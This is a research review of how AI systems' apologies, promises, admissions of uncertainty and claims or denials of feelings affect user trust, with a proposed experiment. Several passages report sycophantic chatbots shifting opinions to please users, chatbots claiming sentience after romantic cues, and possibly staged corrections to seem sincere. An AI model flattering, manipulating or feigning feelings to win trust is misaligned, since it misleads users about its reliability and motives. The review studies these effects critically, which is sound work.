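Esterwood, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, tested a promise made after a failure. Twenty people supervised two simulated self-driving vehicles while playing a simple game for a bonus. The vehicles were supposed to ask for help when they met an obstacle. Each once stopped for no reason without asking, which could cost the participant money. The vehicle then told half the participants, "I promise I'll ask for help when I need it next time," and said nothing to the other half.

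Participants who received the promise rated the vehicles' benevolence 1.37 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for earlier attitudes and experience. Ratings of ability hardly differed (0.06 points), and the difference in integrity was small (0.33) and not statistically significant. The promise seems to have persuaded people that the vehicles meant well, but not that they would drive better.

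This is a little surprising, because keeping a promise takes integrity and ability. Perhaps participants took the promise as a sign that the vehicle was considering their interests. The result is preliminary, though, because each group had only ten people. The estimate for integrity is so uncertain that the true effect could be nearly as large as the one on benevolence, or negative. The vehicles also had no chance to break their promises, so the study can't show whether the ratings would have stayed higher after a second failure.

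*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, summarises work in which a robot's failure to keep a promise lowered trust more sharply than a failure after a simpler attempt to repair trust. It also reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring the robot's perceived ability and integrity as failures accumulate. A vehicle that promises to ask next time therefore risks losing more of its supervisor's trust if it fails again than one that says only "Sorry, I should have asked."

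Evidence on trust repair in general is mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found no consistent benefit from apologies, denials, promises or explanations, and an experiment in which none of these fully restored trust after repeated failures. Timing may account for some of the variation. The paper also describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building when it tried to repair trust after its failure than when it tried during the failure.

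The cause a robot gives for its failure also seems to matter. Among the explanations tested in a navigation task, blaming something external was the most effective and admitting a failure of integrity was the least, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' account. Explanations can also be easier to check than promises. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes both. After delivering something to the wrong room, one robot apologises and promises that it won't happen again, while another says that a smudge on its cameras caused the mistake and that a member of staff has cleaned the lens. A hospital manager could ask the staff about the lens, but could only wait to see whether the first robot made the mistake again.

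### Chatbots that apologise or correct themselves

In an experiment reported in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot called Drew, built on a language model, got a fact wrong. When Drew corrected itself, participants took its willingness to admit the error as a sign of honesty, although some still trusted it less than before the mistake. When the correction came from elsewhere, some participants decided that Drew's earlier friendliness had been manipulative.

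Participants therefore drew conclusions about Drew's character from a factual error, which Kim and colleagues would class as a failure of ability. Self-correction can be better evidence of intent than a claim to be honest, because it gives the user accurate information even though it makes the system look somewhat less competent. But this evidence is limited, because a system could reliably correct small factual mistakes and still mislead users about something more important.

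A suspicious denial can also make listeners reinterpret earlier remarks, but Drew's users had good reason to do so because the chatbot had told them something false. A friendly manner may raise trust at first, then give users more to reinterpret when something goes wrong.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of apology from chatbots: a routine apology, an empathic one and one that explained the mistake. People generally preferred the explanation, but their preferences varied with the kind of mistake and with the person. They disagreed especially about the right apology for hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. Some found the apologies too long or needlessly detailed. Every condition included an apology, so the study can't show whether apologising helped. Preferring an apology also doesn't mean that someone trusts the chatbot that gives it.

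Both studies concern statements made after a mistake, when the user already knows that something has gone wrong. An assistant that says "I will never share what you tell me" in the middle of an ordinary conversation makes a promise that the user had no reason to ask for. The user may never be able to check it, because they may never find out if the assistant leaks the conversation. Player A at least knew that B might be lying and saw some evidence in the final payment.

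An assistant may also sound sincere when it promises to improve but have no way to keep the promise. "It won't happen again" implies that the speaker will remember the mistake and act differently. But an assistant may keep no record of the mistake after the conversation ends, and its underlying model may stay the same until the developer changes it. "I have saved a note to check the date format in future" is a better assurance if the user can open the note and read it.

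## Experiments on AI assistants that describe their honesty, limits or motives

No published experiment appears to have tested whether users' trust in a language-model assistant changes when it volunteers "I am honest", "I am harmless", "I am unbiased" or "I have your interests at heart". Researchers have tested assistants that admit uncertainty, display their abilities or flatter the user, and have asked regular users what makes them feel safe.

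*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) came close to a direct test. It describes seven personality dimensions for chatbots, including honesty, which it defines partly as openness of intentions, meaning that the system explains its goals whether or not anyone has asked. By this definition, volunteering a statement of aims is a sign of honesty, although a user might find it suspicious. But the project's three experiments, with 395 participants in all, varied a chatbot's humour, its service orientation and how artificial it seemed, but not its honesty.

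The first experiment suggests that users may not form a separate impression of a chatbot's honesty. The analysis covered 172 people who got film recommendations from a chatbot and then rated it on 90 statements. The researchers looked for groups of statements that people answered in similar ways, and the statements about honesty did not form a group. Statements about manipulating the user did form a group with others about controlling behaviour, which the researchers called Machiavellianism. People may therefore notice a chatbot's pushiness more readily than its openness. However, 172 people is a small sample for 90 statements, and a chatbot has few chances to be dishonest in a conversation about films.

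Dregger and colleagues also describe work by Contreras (2026), who developed a personality questionnaire for language models. The models' answers were consistent but generally did not predict how human observers judged the models' behaviour.

### Admissions of uncertainty

An assistant that says "I'm not sure" is reporting on its own knowledge. Someone who asks a factual question already wants to know whether the answer is right, so they can easily see why the assistant mentions its doubts.

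How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 decisions for each phrase. With so few, chance could explain the small gap between "I'm completely sure" and "I'm sure" (88%), but not the large gap between confident and doubtful phrases.

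In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested admissions of uncertainty in a setting closer to ordinary use. They cite evidence that models' expressions of confidence and doubt are a poor guide to whether their answers are right, so users who take these phrases at face value can easily misjudge the answers.

The study's 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine called AI system A, which was right about half the questions. One of these groups saw only plain answers. For another, half the answers began with a first-person admission of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

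| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | Willingness to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.90 | 3.25 |
| First-person admissions | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.86 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal admissions | 77.6% | 67.9% | 4.00 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked | not asked |

The researchers chose at random which answers included an admission, so the admissions were unrelated to whether an answer was right. First-person admissions still made people more accurate, probably by prompting them to check. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of the answers with an admission and 23% of those without one.

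The table's figures imply that first-person admissions reduced agreement with the AI's wrong answers from about 67% to about 52%, while agreement with its right answers stayed at about 95% or higher. This calculation is rough because the figures are estimates from statistical models, but Kim, Liao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their own exploratory analysis. The benefit depends on how often the system is wrong. If it were nearly always right, people would have few errors to catch, and the same admissions would mostly slow them down.

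First-person admissions of uncertainty also made people less willing to use the system, while impersonal ones did not. This may be because "I'm not sure" describes the speaker, whereas "It's not clear" describes the evidence. People who saw impersonal admissions still agreed less often with the answers that carried one (71%) than with those that didn't (85%). They may have doubted those answers without thinking less of the system.

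Neither kind of admission reliably changed how trustworthy people believed the system was. The trustworthiness score averages ratings of six statements, so an admission that made the system seem more honest but less capable could leave the score unchanged.

*How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a master's thesis at Aalborg University that measured integrity, competence and benevolence separately. The three students, Cecilie Ellegaard Jacobsen, Emma Holtegaard Hansen and Tania Argot, asked 24 people to answer 20 yes-or-no trivia questions with help from a chatbot based on ChatGPT. The chatbot sounded either confident or uncertain, and it called itself either "I" (personal) or "the system" (impersonal), which gave four styles. An uncertain personal answer, for example, might begin "I think maybe", and a confident impersonal one "The system has found that".

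After five questions in each style, participants rated the chatbot's integrity, competence and benevolence from 1 to 5. Integrity averaged 3.52 for the uncertain personal style, in which the chatbot voiced its own doubts, and 3.03 for the uncertain impersonal style, in which it reported doubts about "the system". Competence averaged 2.75 for the uncertain personal style and 3.40 for each of the confident styles. Benevolence ratings did not differ reliably.

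The integrity result compares only two uncertain styles. The uncertain personal style did not score reliably higher on integrity than the confident styles, so the thesis doesn't show that a chatbot seems more honest when it admits doubt than when it expresses none.

Participants could also see Google's top search result for each question. They chose Google over the chatbot as their main source more often when the chatbot used the uncertain personal style than when it used the confident impersonal one. A chatbot can therefore seem to have slightly more integrity because of how it words its doubts, yet still lose users to another source. Their choice is reasonable for factual questions, because an honest source that doesn't know the answer is of little use.

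In the students' interviews, people disagreed about what uncertainty meant. Witten quotes one participant who said "It felt honest when it said 'I'm not sure'", and another who lost trust immediately when the chatbot was too assertive. Others dismissed an answer as soon as they read "I think".

The students who ran this study recruited a small number of participants through their own networks. Each participant saw all four styles, and several said that an uncertain start affected how they saw the chatbot afterwards. The chatbot generated its answers during the session, so the styles may have differed in more than the intended phrases.

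### Standing warnings, marked passages and corrections

Many assistants permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that such disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust, and that some participants took them as signs of honesty or self-awareness. Banners at the top of the screen had the least influence, perhaps because people had learned to ignore them.

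A permanent notice gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment, admissions appeared with only half the answers, so users had a reason to treat those answers differently. An admission tied to a particular answer is therefore more likely to change what people do than a general one, which may improve the system's image without making anyone more careful. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for designers, suggests phrases such as "I am not entirely certain that". It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with users.

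More precise warnings can cause problems too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for a whole answer, for individual relations within it, and for tokens (words or parts of words). Showing it for tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not help them spot errors. Showing it for relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches.

One possible explanation is that users assume a passage is reliable when the system flags no doubt about it. But if the system is bad at flagging its doubts, users have no reason to place extra confidence in those passages.

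Assistants can also show honesty by correcting themselves. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* describes an experiment in which a social chatbot named Drew made a factual error. One group learned of the error from Drew itself, another from a web page and a third from an expert. The source of the correction accounted for about 7.5% of the variation in how trustworthy people found Drew. One person who saw Drew correct itself said that a small amount of misinformation made the bot "feel more real". This is a reason for caution, because a company could program harmless mistakes and prompt corrections to make its chatbot seem sincere.

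### Displays of capability

In their experiment with Reddit users, Mao and colleagues also tested whether displaying more abilities increases trust. One panel offered only a summary of the post. A fuller one also tagged the post's topic and checked its facts, and a header gave the number of functions. People who saw the fuller panel rated the assistant as more multifunctional, but the display had no reliable effect on how able, principled or caring they thought the assistant was.

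The rationale that some participants saw had no reliable effect either. Its effect on perceived benevolence had a p-value of 0.021, but this rose to 0.123 after the researchers corrected for making 12 main comparisons. Without a correction, 12 independent comparisons have about a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if there are no real effects. About a quarter of those who received a rationale later said there hadn't been one, which may have weakened any real effect. A larger experiment with a more noticeable explanation would better test whether giving reasons makes an assistant seem caring.

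The correlations within the questionnaire suggest a stronger effect than the experiment found. People who thought the assistant had more functions also thought it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent rated it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence. If the first link were causal, the fuller panel should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.23 on the researchers' standardised scale (0.39 × 0.60). The direct comparison between groups showed a difference of only 0.13, which was not reliable after correction. Part of the correlation may arise because people who like an assistant rate it highly on everything.

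The panel displayed what the assistant could do, but the assistant made no claims about itself. If it had said "I can check this post's facts", the effect might have been similar, because users would have seen the result straight away. "I am highly intelligent" would be closer to the television vendor's boasts. The vendor's good reviews did raise ratings of his benevolence and integrity, but they came from customers and described how he had treated them, whereas a list of functions doesn't describe how an assistant treats people.

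### Privacy and assumed confidentiality

Users can check a list of functions more easily than a promise of privacy, and the model that writes the promise may lack the information to make it accurately. Suppose an assistant in a messaging app tells a user that it doesn't know where they are. A minute later it recommends a nearby café, because the app has passed on the user's location. The user may well conclude that the assistant lied, although the model may only have repeated what assistants usually say about location.

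Some users consider an assistant discreet because of what they think AI is. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. The participants wrote 92 diary entries over two weeks, and each then gave an interview.

Seventeen of them said they felt safer from judgement or unwanted sharing with AI than with people. One thought AI was unlikely to "spill information to someone without my permission". Another, whom the study calls April, felt safe because AI "can't form opinions about you". April's confidence came from thinking the assistant had no mind, so an assistant that said "I would never judge you" might weaken that confidence by implying that it could judge.

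April was also one of six participants who worried about losing control of their data and expected the company to use it for advertising or in other unwelcome ways. This matches Manzini and colleagues' distinction between trust in an assistant and trust in its developer. A friendly "your secrets are safe with me" would do little to reassure April, who was worried about the company. A setting that deletes stored conversations would address that worry better, if the company could show that it works.

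The diary form asked which aspects of the AI's responses had influenced participants' trust. Volpato and colleagues identified 18 themes in the diaries and interviews, including checking the AI's answers against other sources, learning to shape its responses and receiving advice that suited the person's situation. None concerned an assistant's statements about its own honesty or safety.

This is weak evidence that such statements were not a major source of trust for these users. The researchers reported only themes that applied to at least six people, so they may have left out one or two participants' strong reactions to an assurance. They also recruited only regular users, which excluded anyone who had already quit because a remark made them suspicious.

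Some participants also described AI as objective and unbiased, apparently because it isn't human. An assistant that told them "I am unbiased" would be repeating what they already believed. Gruenfeld and Wyer's work on newspaper statements suggests that hearing this could make them less sure it was true, but nobody seems to have tested this with assistants.

### Compliments and apparent motives

Half of the participants in Volpato and colleagues' study worried that AI tells people what they want to hear. One suggested that companies design AI to be comforting because customers would leave if it kept disagreeing with them. People who think this way see supportive language as a sign of a commercial motive.

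The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which participants discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either kept its opinion or gradually changed it to match the participant's, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral.

When the chatbot changed its opinion to agree with people and also complimented them, they became more sceptical and found the conversation less genuine. When it changed its opinion in a neutral tone, they noticed the change much less and often found the chatbot more authentic. People noticed the flattery but often missed the change of opinion, which was more important.

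Like a compliment, the assurance "I have your interests at heart" openly seeks the user's goodwill, so it might also make people sceptical when an assistant already seems eager to please. The comparison is imperfect because an assurance praises the speaker rather than the listener. Users also can't treat a lack of flattery as evidence that an assistant is independent, because the neutral chatbot that changed its opinion influenced people without arousing much suspicion.

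Confident or persuasive language doesn't reliably increase trust either. *The Transparency Trap* predicted that persuasion cues would increase trust, but they did not. The Aalborg chatbot did seem more competent when it expressed confidence in particular answers. People may accept "I'm sure that the answer is no" as information but dismiss a generally persuasive style as salesmanship.

### An experiment on volunteered assurances

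An experiment could test volunteered assurances by having people ask an assistant for a soup recipe and then for advice on which of three saucepans to buy. Researchers would write all the replies in advance, so that participants differed only in what came after the recipe. There would be four main groups:

- **No statement:** the assistant adds a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "Lentils keep well in a sealed jar."
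- **Volunteered:** it adds, "I am not trying to deceive you."
- **Requested:** the participant first sends a prepared message asking, "Are you trying to deceive me?", and the assistant gives the same denial.
- **After an accusation:** the participant sends, "I think you are trying to deceive me", and the assistant again gives the same denial.

Questioning or accusing the assistant makes people think about deception, whatever it replies. Two more groups should therefore send the same question or accusation but receive only the neutral sentence. Comparing each with the group that sent the same message and received the denial would isolate the effect of the denial, although people may interpret a failure to answer as evasion.

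After recommending a saucepan, the assistant would offer a link to buy it. Participants would earn a bonus for choosing the best-value pan. They could accept the recommendation or give up 10 cents of the bonus to see an independent test first. This choice would measure reliance on the assistant when it might be favouring a brand that pays its developer. Recording the choice is better than asking about it. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' study, people said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers but clicked on a link for only about a third.

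Participants would also rate the assistant's benevolence, with questions that don't repeat the wording of the denial. Researchers need both measures because they can change by different amounts. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that exposing an AI's manipulative tactics lowered belief in its good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations and intended reliance by 0.52.

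The results could support several explanations of how people interpret the volunteered denial:

| How people interpret the denial | Benevolence rating | Paying to check | Further result that would support this |
|---|---|---|---|
| They believe it | Higher | Less often | The denial also helps when someone has asked for it |
| They wonder why the assistant raised the subject | Lower | More often | The harm disappears when someone has asked or accused |
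| They see an attempt to persuade them | Lower | More often | The harm is greater when the assistant's developer sells the recommended pan |
| It reminds them of a risk | Unchanged | More often | A general warning about online shopping has the same effect |
| They ignore it | Unchanged | Equally often | The estimates are precise enough to rule out a meaningful difference |

Some of the comparisons in the last column need extra groups, such as one in which the developer sells the pan and one that reads the general warning. An average effect of zero could hide opposite reactions among participants, as it may in research on confidentiality promises. Researchers should therefore measure how suspicious participants are of AI about a week before the conversation. Asking just beforehand would make everyone think about deception and spoil the comparison.

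The experiment would need about 235 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference in benevolence ratings on a seven-point scale, if the ratings varied as much as they did in Mao and colleagues' study. Detecting a rise in paid checking from 30% to 40% would take about 355 people per group, or roughly 2,100 for the first six groups. A week later, researchers could ask participants what they remembered about the assistant, to test whether some recalled a link with deception but had forgotten the denial.

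## How claims and denials of feelings affect judgements of intent

An assistant can influence what users think of its intentions without mentioning honesty or safety. A user who reads "I care about you" may infer that the assistant has a mind and can therefore mean well. If the assistant says "I have no feelings", the user may conclude that it can have neither good nor bad intentions. Both inferences begin with mind attribution, which means judging whether a system has thoughts, feelings or intentions.

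Users may not infer intent from an assistant's claim to have feelings. They may take "I care about you" as a stock phrase and infer nothing about whether the assistant has a mind. Or they may accept that it has some sort of mind and still wonder what it wants.

### Feelings, intelligence and intentions

Psychologists usually find that people judge minds on at least two dimensions. One is experience, the capacity for sensations and emotions. Another is intelligence or agency, the capacity for reasoning and planning. People may think that ChatGPT remembers and reasons well but can't be afraid.

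Intention is harder to classify as intellectual or emotional. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, had people rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states, and "planning" and "deciding" grouped with intelligence. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked about 40 capacities of language models, and "having intentions" fell into a mainly emotional group, along with "having free will" and "being self-aware". People seem to distinguish making a plan from wanting something.

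An assistant that says "I have no feelings" may lead users to conclude that it has no aims of its own, but a lack of feelings doesn't rule out aims. For example, a shopping assistant without feelings could still be set to steer customers towards the most profitable products.

### Who thinks ChatGPT may be conscious

In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100. About 67% chose a number above 1. People who used such tools more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

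Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 US adults the same question in the summer of 2024, and 57% chose a number above 1, though most of these people were far from sure that ChatGPT was conscious. The median rating was 6, so at least half the participants put ChatGPT very near the bottom of the scale. When they rated it on the 20 mental states, the average was 59 out of 100 for those related to intelligence and 12 for those related to experience.

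In the 2024 study, people who often used companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT was more conscious, while use of ordinary chatbots made no clear difference. Using companion apps may lead people to see minds in software, or people who already do may be more likely to use them.

Such ratings may not record firm beliefs. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people who describe a chatbot's consciousness in the same words can be in quite different states of mind. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) asked participants how conscious AI assistants seem during a conversation and whether they really are conscious. Answers to the first question correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with answers to the study's other questions about AI experience, so a user can apparently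 feel that an assistant is conscious while believing that it isn't.

### Do claims of feelings create the impression of a mind?

The closest evidence comes from *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), in which a small group of Koreans rated how conscious a chatbot seemed in samples of its conversation. They rated it much higher in passages where it expressed its own emotions and lower in passages where it displayed knowledge. Passages that showed empathy scored neither higher nor lower. This pattern suggests that "I feel sad about this" should make a chatbot seem more conscious than "That must be hard for you."

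The study compared different passages rather than the same passage with and without a claim of feelings, so the emotional passages may also have differed from the others in other ways. The averages also hide disagreement among participants. *AI models as consciousness attributors* notes that the same cue made the chatbot seem more conscious to some participants and less conscious to others.

In longer conversations, a chatbot's claims of feeling and a user's belief that it is sentient can develop together. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of 19 people. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed to feel emotions or otherwise implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. The logs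 come from people whose conversations went badly, so they aren't evidence of how often such claims convince other users. But they suggest that when a chatbot says "I feel it too", it may be responding to the user's affection, which makes the statement poor evidence of an inner life.

The same claims can leave most readers unconvinced. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* recounts that Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. In the transcripts he released, LaMDA claimed to be aware of its existence and to feel "happy or sad at times". Few if any experts agreed with him. Lemoine sought legal representation for the model, so he evidently thought it had interests to protect. The statements quoted here are no better grounds for his sympathy than for alarm, because a system that is happy or sad at times could mean people well or ill.

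### Whether a humanlike system gains trust

Many researchers worry that humanlike AI will lead people to trust it more than its reliability warrants. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) lists this excessive trust among the harms that others have identified.

*The Mind in the Machine*, an early and much-cited 2014 study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, examined how people responded to a self-driving car with a name, a voice and a gender. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust* reports that people with the humanlike car said they trusted it more. Their heart rates were also calmer during an accident scenario, and they blamed the car less afterwards.

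The researchers chose the car's name and voice, and neither is a claim to have feelings. The trust was also about ability. Waytz described it in Slate as trust that the car would "operate competently". A passenger can expect a car to brake in time without having a view on whether it cares about them.

#### Taking ChatGPT's advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming tested whether people who attribute consciousness to ChatGPT also follow its advice. Their 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as participants' first answers were. When the advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

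People who thought ChatGPT more conscious switched slightly less often, but the correlation (−0.10) explains only about 1% of the variation. Colombatto and colleagues had enlarged their sample after seeing inconclusive early results, which makes the p-value of 0.043 less convincing. The data do count against a positive link, since they were roughly 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one.

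People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale, whereas people who thought it more capable of experience switched less. The researchers suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased. The negative link may also partly reflect differences between the people themselves, since companion-app users thought ChatGPT more conscious and took less of its advice.

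When the researchers asked people how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general, trust correlated positively with how conscious people thought ChatGPT was (+0.25). A study that used only the questionnaire would have supported the worry about humanlike AI.

The task is of limited use for studying judgements of intent, because people have little reason to suspect that ChatGPT would lie about the population of Colombia. Participants mainly had to judge whether it knew the answer. Whether it meant well might matter more to people seeking advice about a divorce.

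#### Warmth, competence and empathy

Colombatto and her colleagues measured beliefs that people already held. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instead changed how a chatbot behaved. In their study, 115 people, mostly young adults, each held 18 conversations with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers used instructions to vary the model's warmth and competence for about half the participants, and its cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for the rest.

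The table gives the change in ratings, on seven-point scales, when each quality went from its lowest level to its highest.

| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No reliable change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No reliable change |

Affective empathy, the quality closest to "I feel sad for you", made the chatbot seem more human but not more trusted. Competence raised trust without making the chatbot seem more human. Warmth raised both ratings, though it increased trust only about a quarter as much as competence did.

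Cognitive empathy also raised trust, perhaps because it made the chatbot seem more competent. The instructions to show cognitive empathy raised ratings of competence by 0.80 points but ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.31. Participants may have thought a chatbot that understood their problem was better at its job.

The instructions changed the chatbot's whole manner, so the results don't show the effect of a single sentence about feelings. The conversations included personal subjects such as relationships, where feelings should matter more. People found the chatbot more humanlike when they discussed these subjects, but they did not trust it more.

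#### Videos that present AI as a companion

Other people can also encourage users to see a mind in a language model. In the first of two experiments, Chen and colleagues showed 470 participants either no video or a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video described the models as having agency and intentions. Participants then rated the models' mental capacities from 1 to 7.

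The companion video raised the average rating for emotional capacities to 2.15, still low on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.62 in the other groups. It also raised the average for cognitive capacities to 5.00, compared with 4.47. The overall effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

People who watched the companion video trusted the models' outputs less than people who watched the tool video (4.31 vs. 4.77). The group that watched no video fell between the two, so the difference could be because the companion video lowered trust, the tool video raised it, or both.

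In the second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The one clear difference was that people who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of the answers that contradicted themselves, compared with 62% across all groups. Thinking of Theta as a machine may have made people slightly more alert to its mistakes, but they were no more credulous when they thought of it as a companion.

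The videos came from researchers, and users might give less weight to the same message from an assistant with something to gain. But a claim the assistant makes during a conversation may have more emotional force.

#### Children and a robot without feelings

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises work by Straten and colleagues on children who learned that a robot lacks human psychological capacities. The children saw the robot as less human in some respects and trusted it less on some measures, but felt just as close to it.

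If learning that a robot has no feelings lowers children's trust, some of that trust presumably depended on thinking it had them. In the experiments above, adults' willingness to follow factual advice showed no such dependence. Age could explain the difference, but so could what was measured. A child who trusts a robot may be judging whether it is a good friend, while the adults answering questions about populations were judging whether ChatGPT was right. The finding about closeness is a further reason to doubt that an AI saying "I have no feelings" would do much to weaken an attachment.

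### When a mind implies a motive

A system that can care about its user could also resent or exploit them. Believing that an assistant has a mind can therefore raise or lower a user's trust, depending on whether they think it is more likely to feel goodwill or ill will toward them.

Suppose a user thinks that an assistant without a mind gives bad advice 10% of the time, always by mistake. They think an assistant with a mind would give bad advice 5% of the time if it meant well, because it would be more careful, and 50% of the time if it meant ill. If they believe that 5% of assistants with minds mean ill, they should expect bad advice from such an assistant about 7% of the time, so a convincing claim of feelings would raise their trust. If they believe that 20% mean ill, they should expect bad advice 14% of the time, so the same claim would lower their trust. With these invented figures,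 the claim lowers trust when the user believes that more than about 11% of assistants with minds mean ill.

Among users who had suspected that an assistant had a mind, a denial of feelings should reassure those who feared manipulation and disappoint those who had counted on its goodwill. April, the regular AI user who felt safe with AI because it seemed to have no mind, might find "I have no feelings" comforting and "I care about you" slightly worrying.

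There is little evidence for this darker inference. The negative link between experience and advice-taking fits it, but also fits the simpler explanation that people think an emotional system is less accurate. Some findings point the other way. People blamed the humanlike car less for the accident, even though a car with a mind might have seemed more responsible. Mao and colleagues also found that people who saw an assistant as more like a person rated it as more benevolent. Perhaps most people assume that a friendly assistant with a mind would be kind, until something gives them a reason to think otherwise.

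A claim of feelings could also damage trust by seeming false. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* notes that most experts think there is little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. A user who knows this may take "I really do care about you" as a sign that the assistant, or the company behind it, is willing to say things it can't support, and so think less of its integrity without believing that the assistant has a mind. "I don't know whether I have feelings" avoids that problem, but it leaves open both possibilities that a mind brings.

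Researchers do not yet seem to have directly compared how claims and denials of feelings affect judgements of an AI system's intent. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) says that even the causes of perceived AI consciousness have received little direct study. The proposed experiment with the soup recipe and the saucepans could be adapted to make this comparison. The assistant would add a claim of feelings, a denial, a statement of uncertainty or a neutral sentence, and participants would separately rate its capacity for experience, its intelligence and its intentions. They would also use its help to choose a pan and to answer a factual question. If a claim of feelings makes people suspect a motive, it should reduce their reliance on the assistant much more for the purchase than for the factual question.

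## How outside information about an assistant's motives changes trust

Users can learn about an assistant's motives from sources other than its own account. They may read news reports, see a warning beside its answers or check its claims themselves. An assistant with bad intentions has an obvious reason to call itself honest. An independent tester usually has less to gain from calling the assistant honest, so the tester's word can be better evidence if the tester has examined how the assistant behaves.

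In experiments, outside information often changes people's opinion of an assistant's motives more than it changes what they do with its answers.

### Descriptions given before a conversation

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 participants to try the same mental health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about users' well-being and another that it was manipulative. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, the researchers warned the last group that the chatbot would be nice to people only to sell them a service.

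About half the participants used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model. The table shows their average agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative | Told it was caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| It is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
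| It was generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 3.89 | 3.83 | 4.83 |

Describing the chatbot as manipulative lowered its trustworthiness rating by 0.78 points compared with describing it as having no motives, but barely changed the ratings for advice and recommendation. With roughly 50 people in each group, the fall in trustworthiness is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, and the rise from 4.59 to 5.13 could be due to chance. The difference between the caring and manipulative descriptions is much clearer.

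Many people who were warned that the chatbot was manipulative didn't believe it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those who heard the caring description believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral description and 44% for the warning. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) puts the figure for the warning at 24%, which fits the published averages better. Among GPT-3 users who judged the chatbot manipulative, all the averages match multiples of 1/16, so there were probably 16 of these users. Even if all 16 had heard the warning, they would be about a third of the GPT-3 users who heard it, which is still below 44%.

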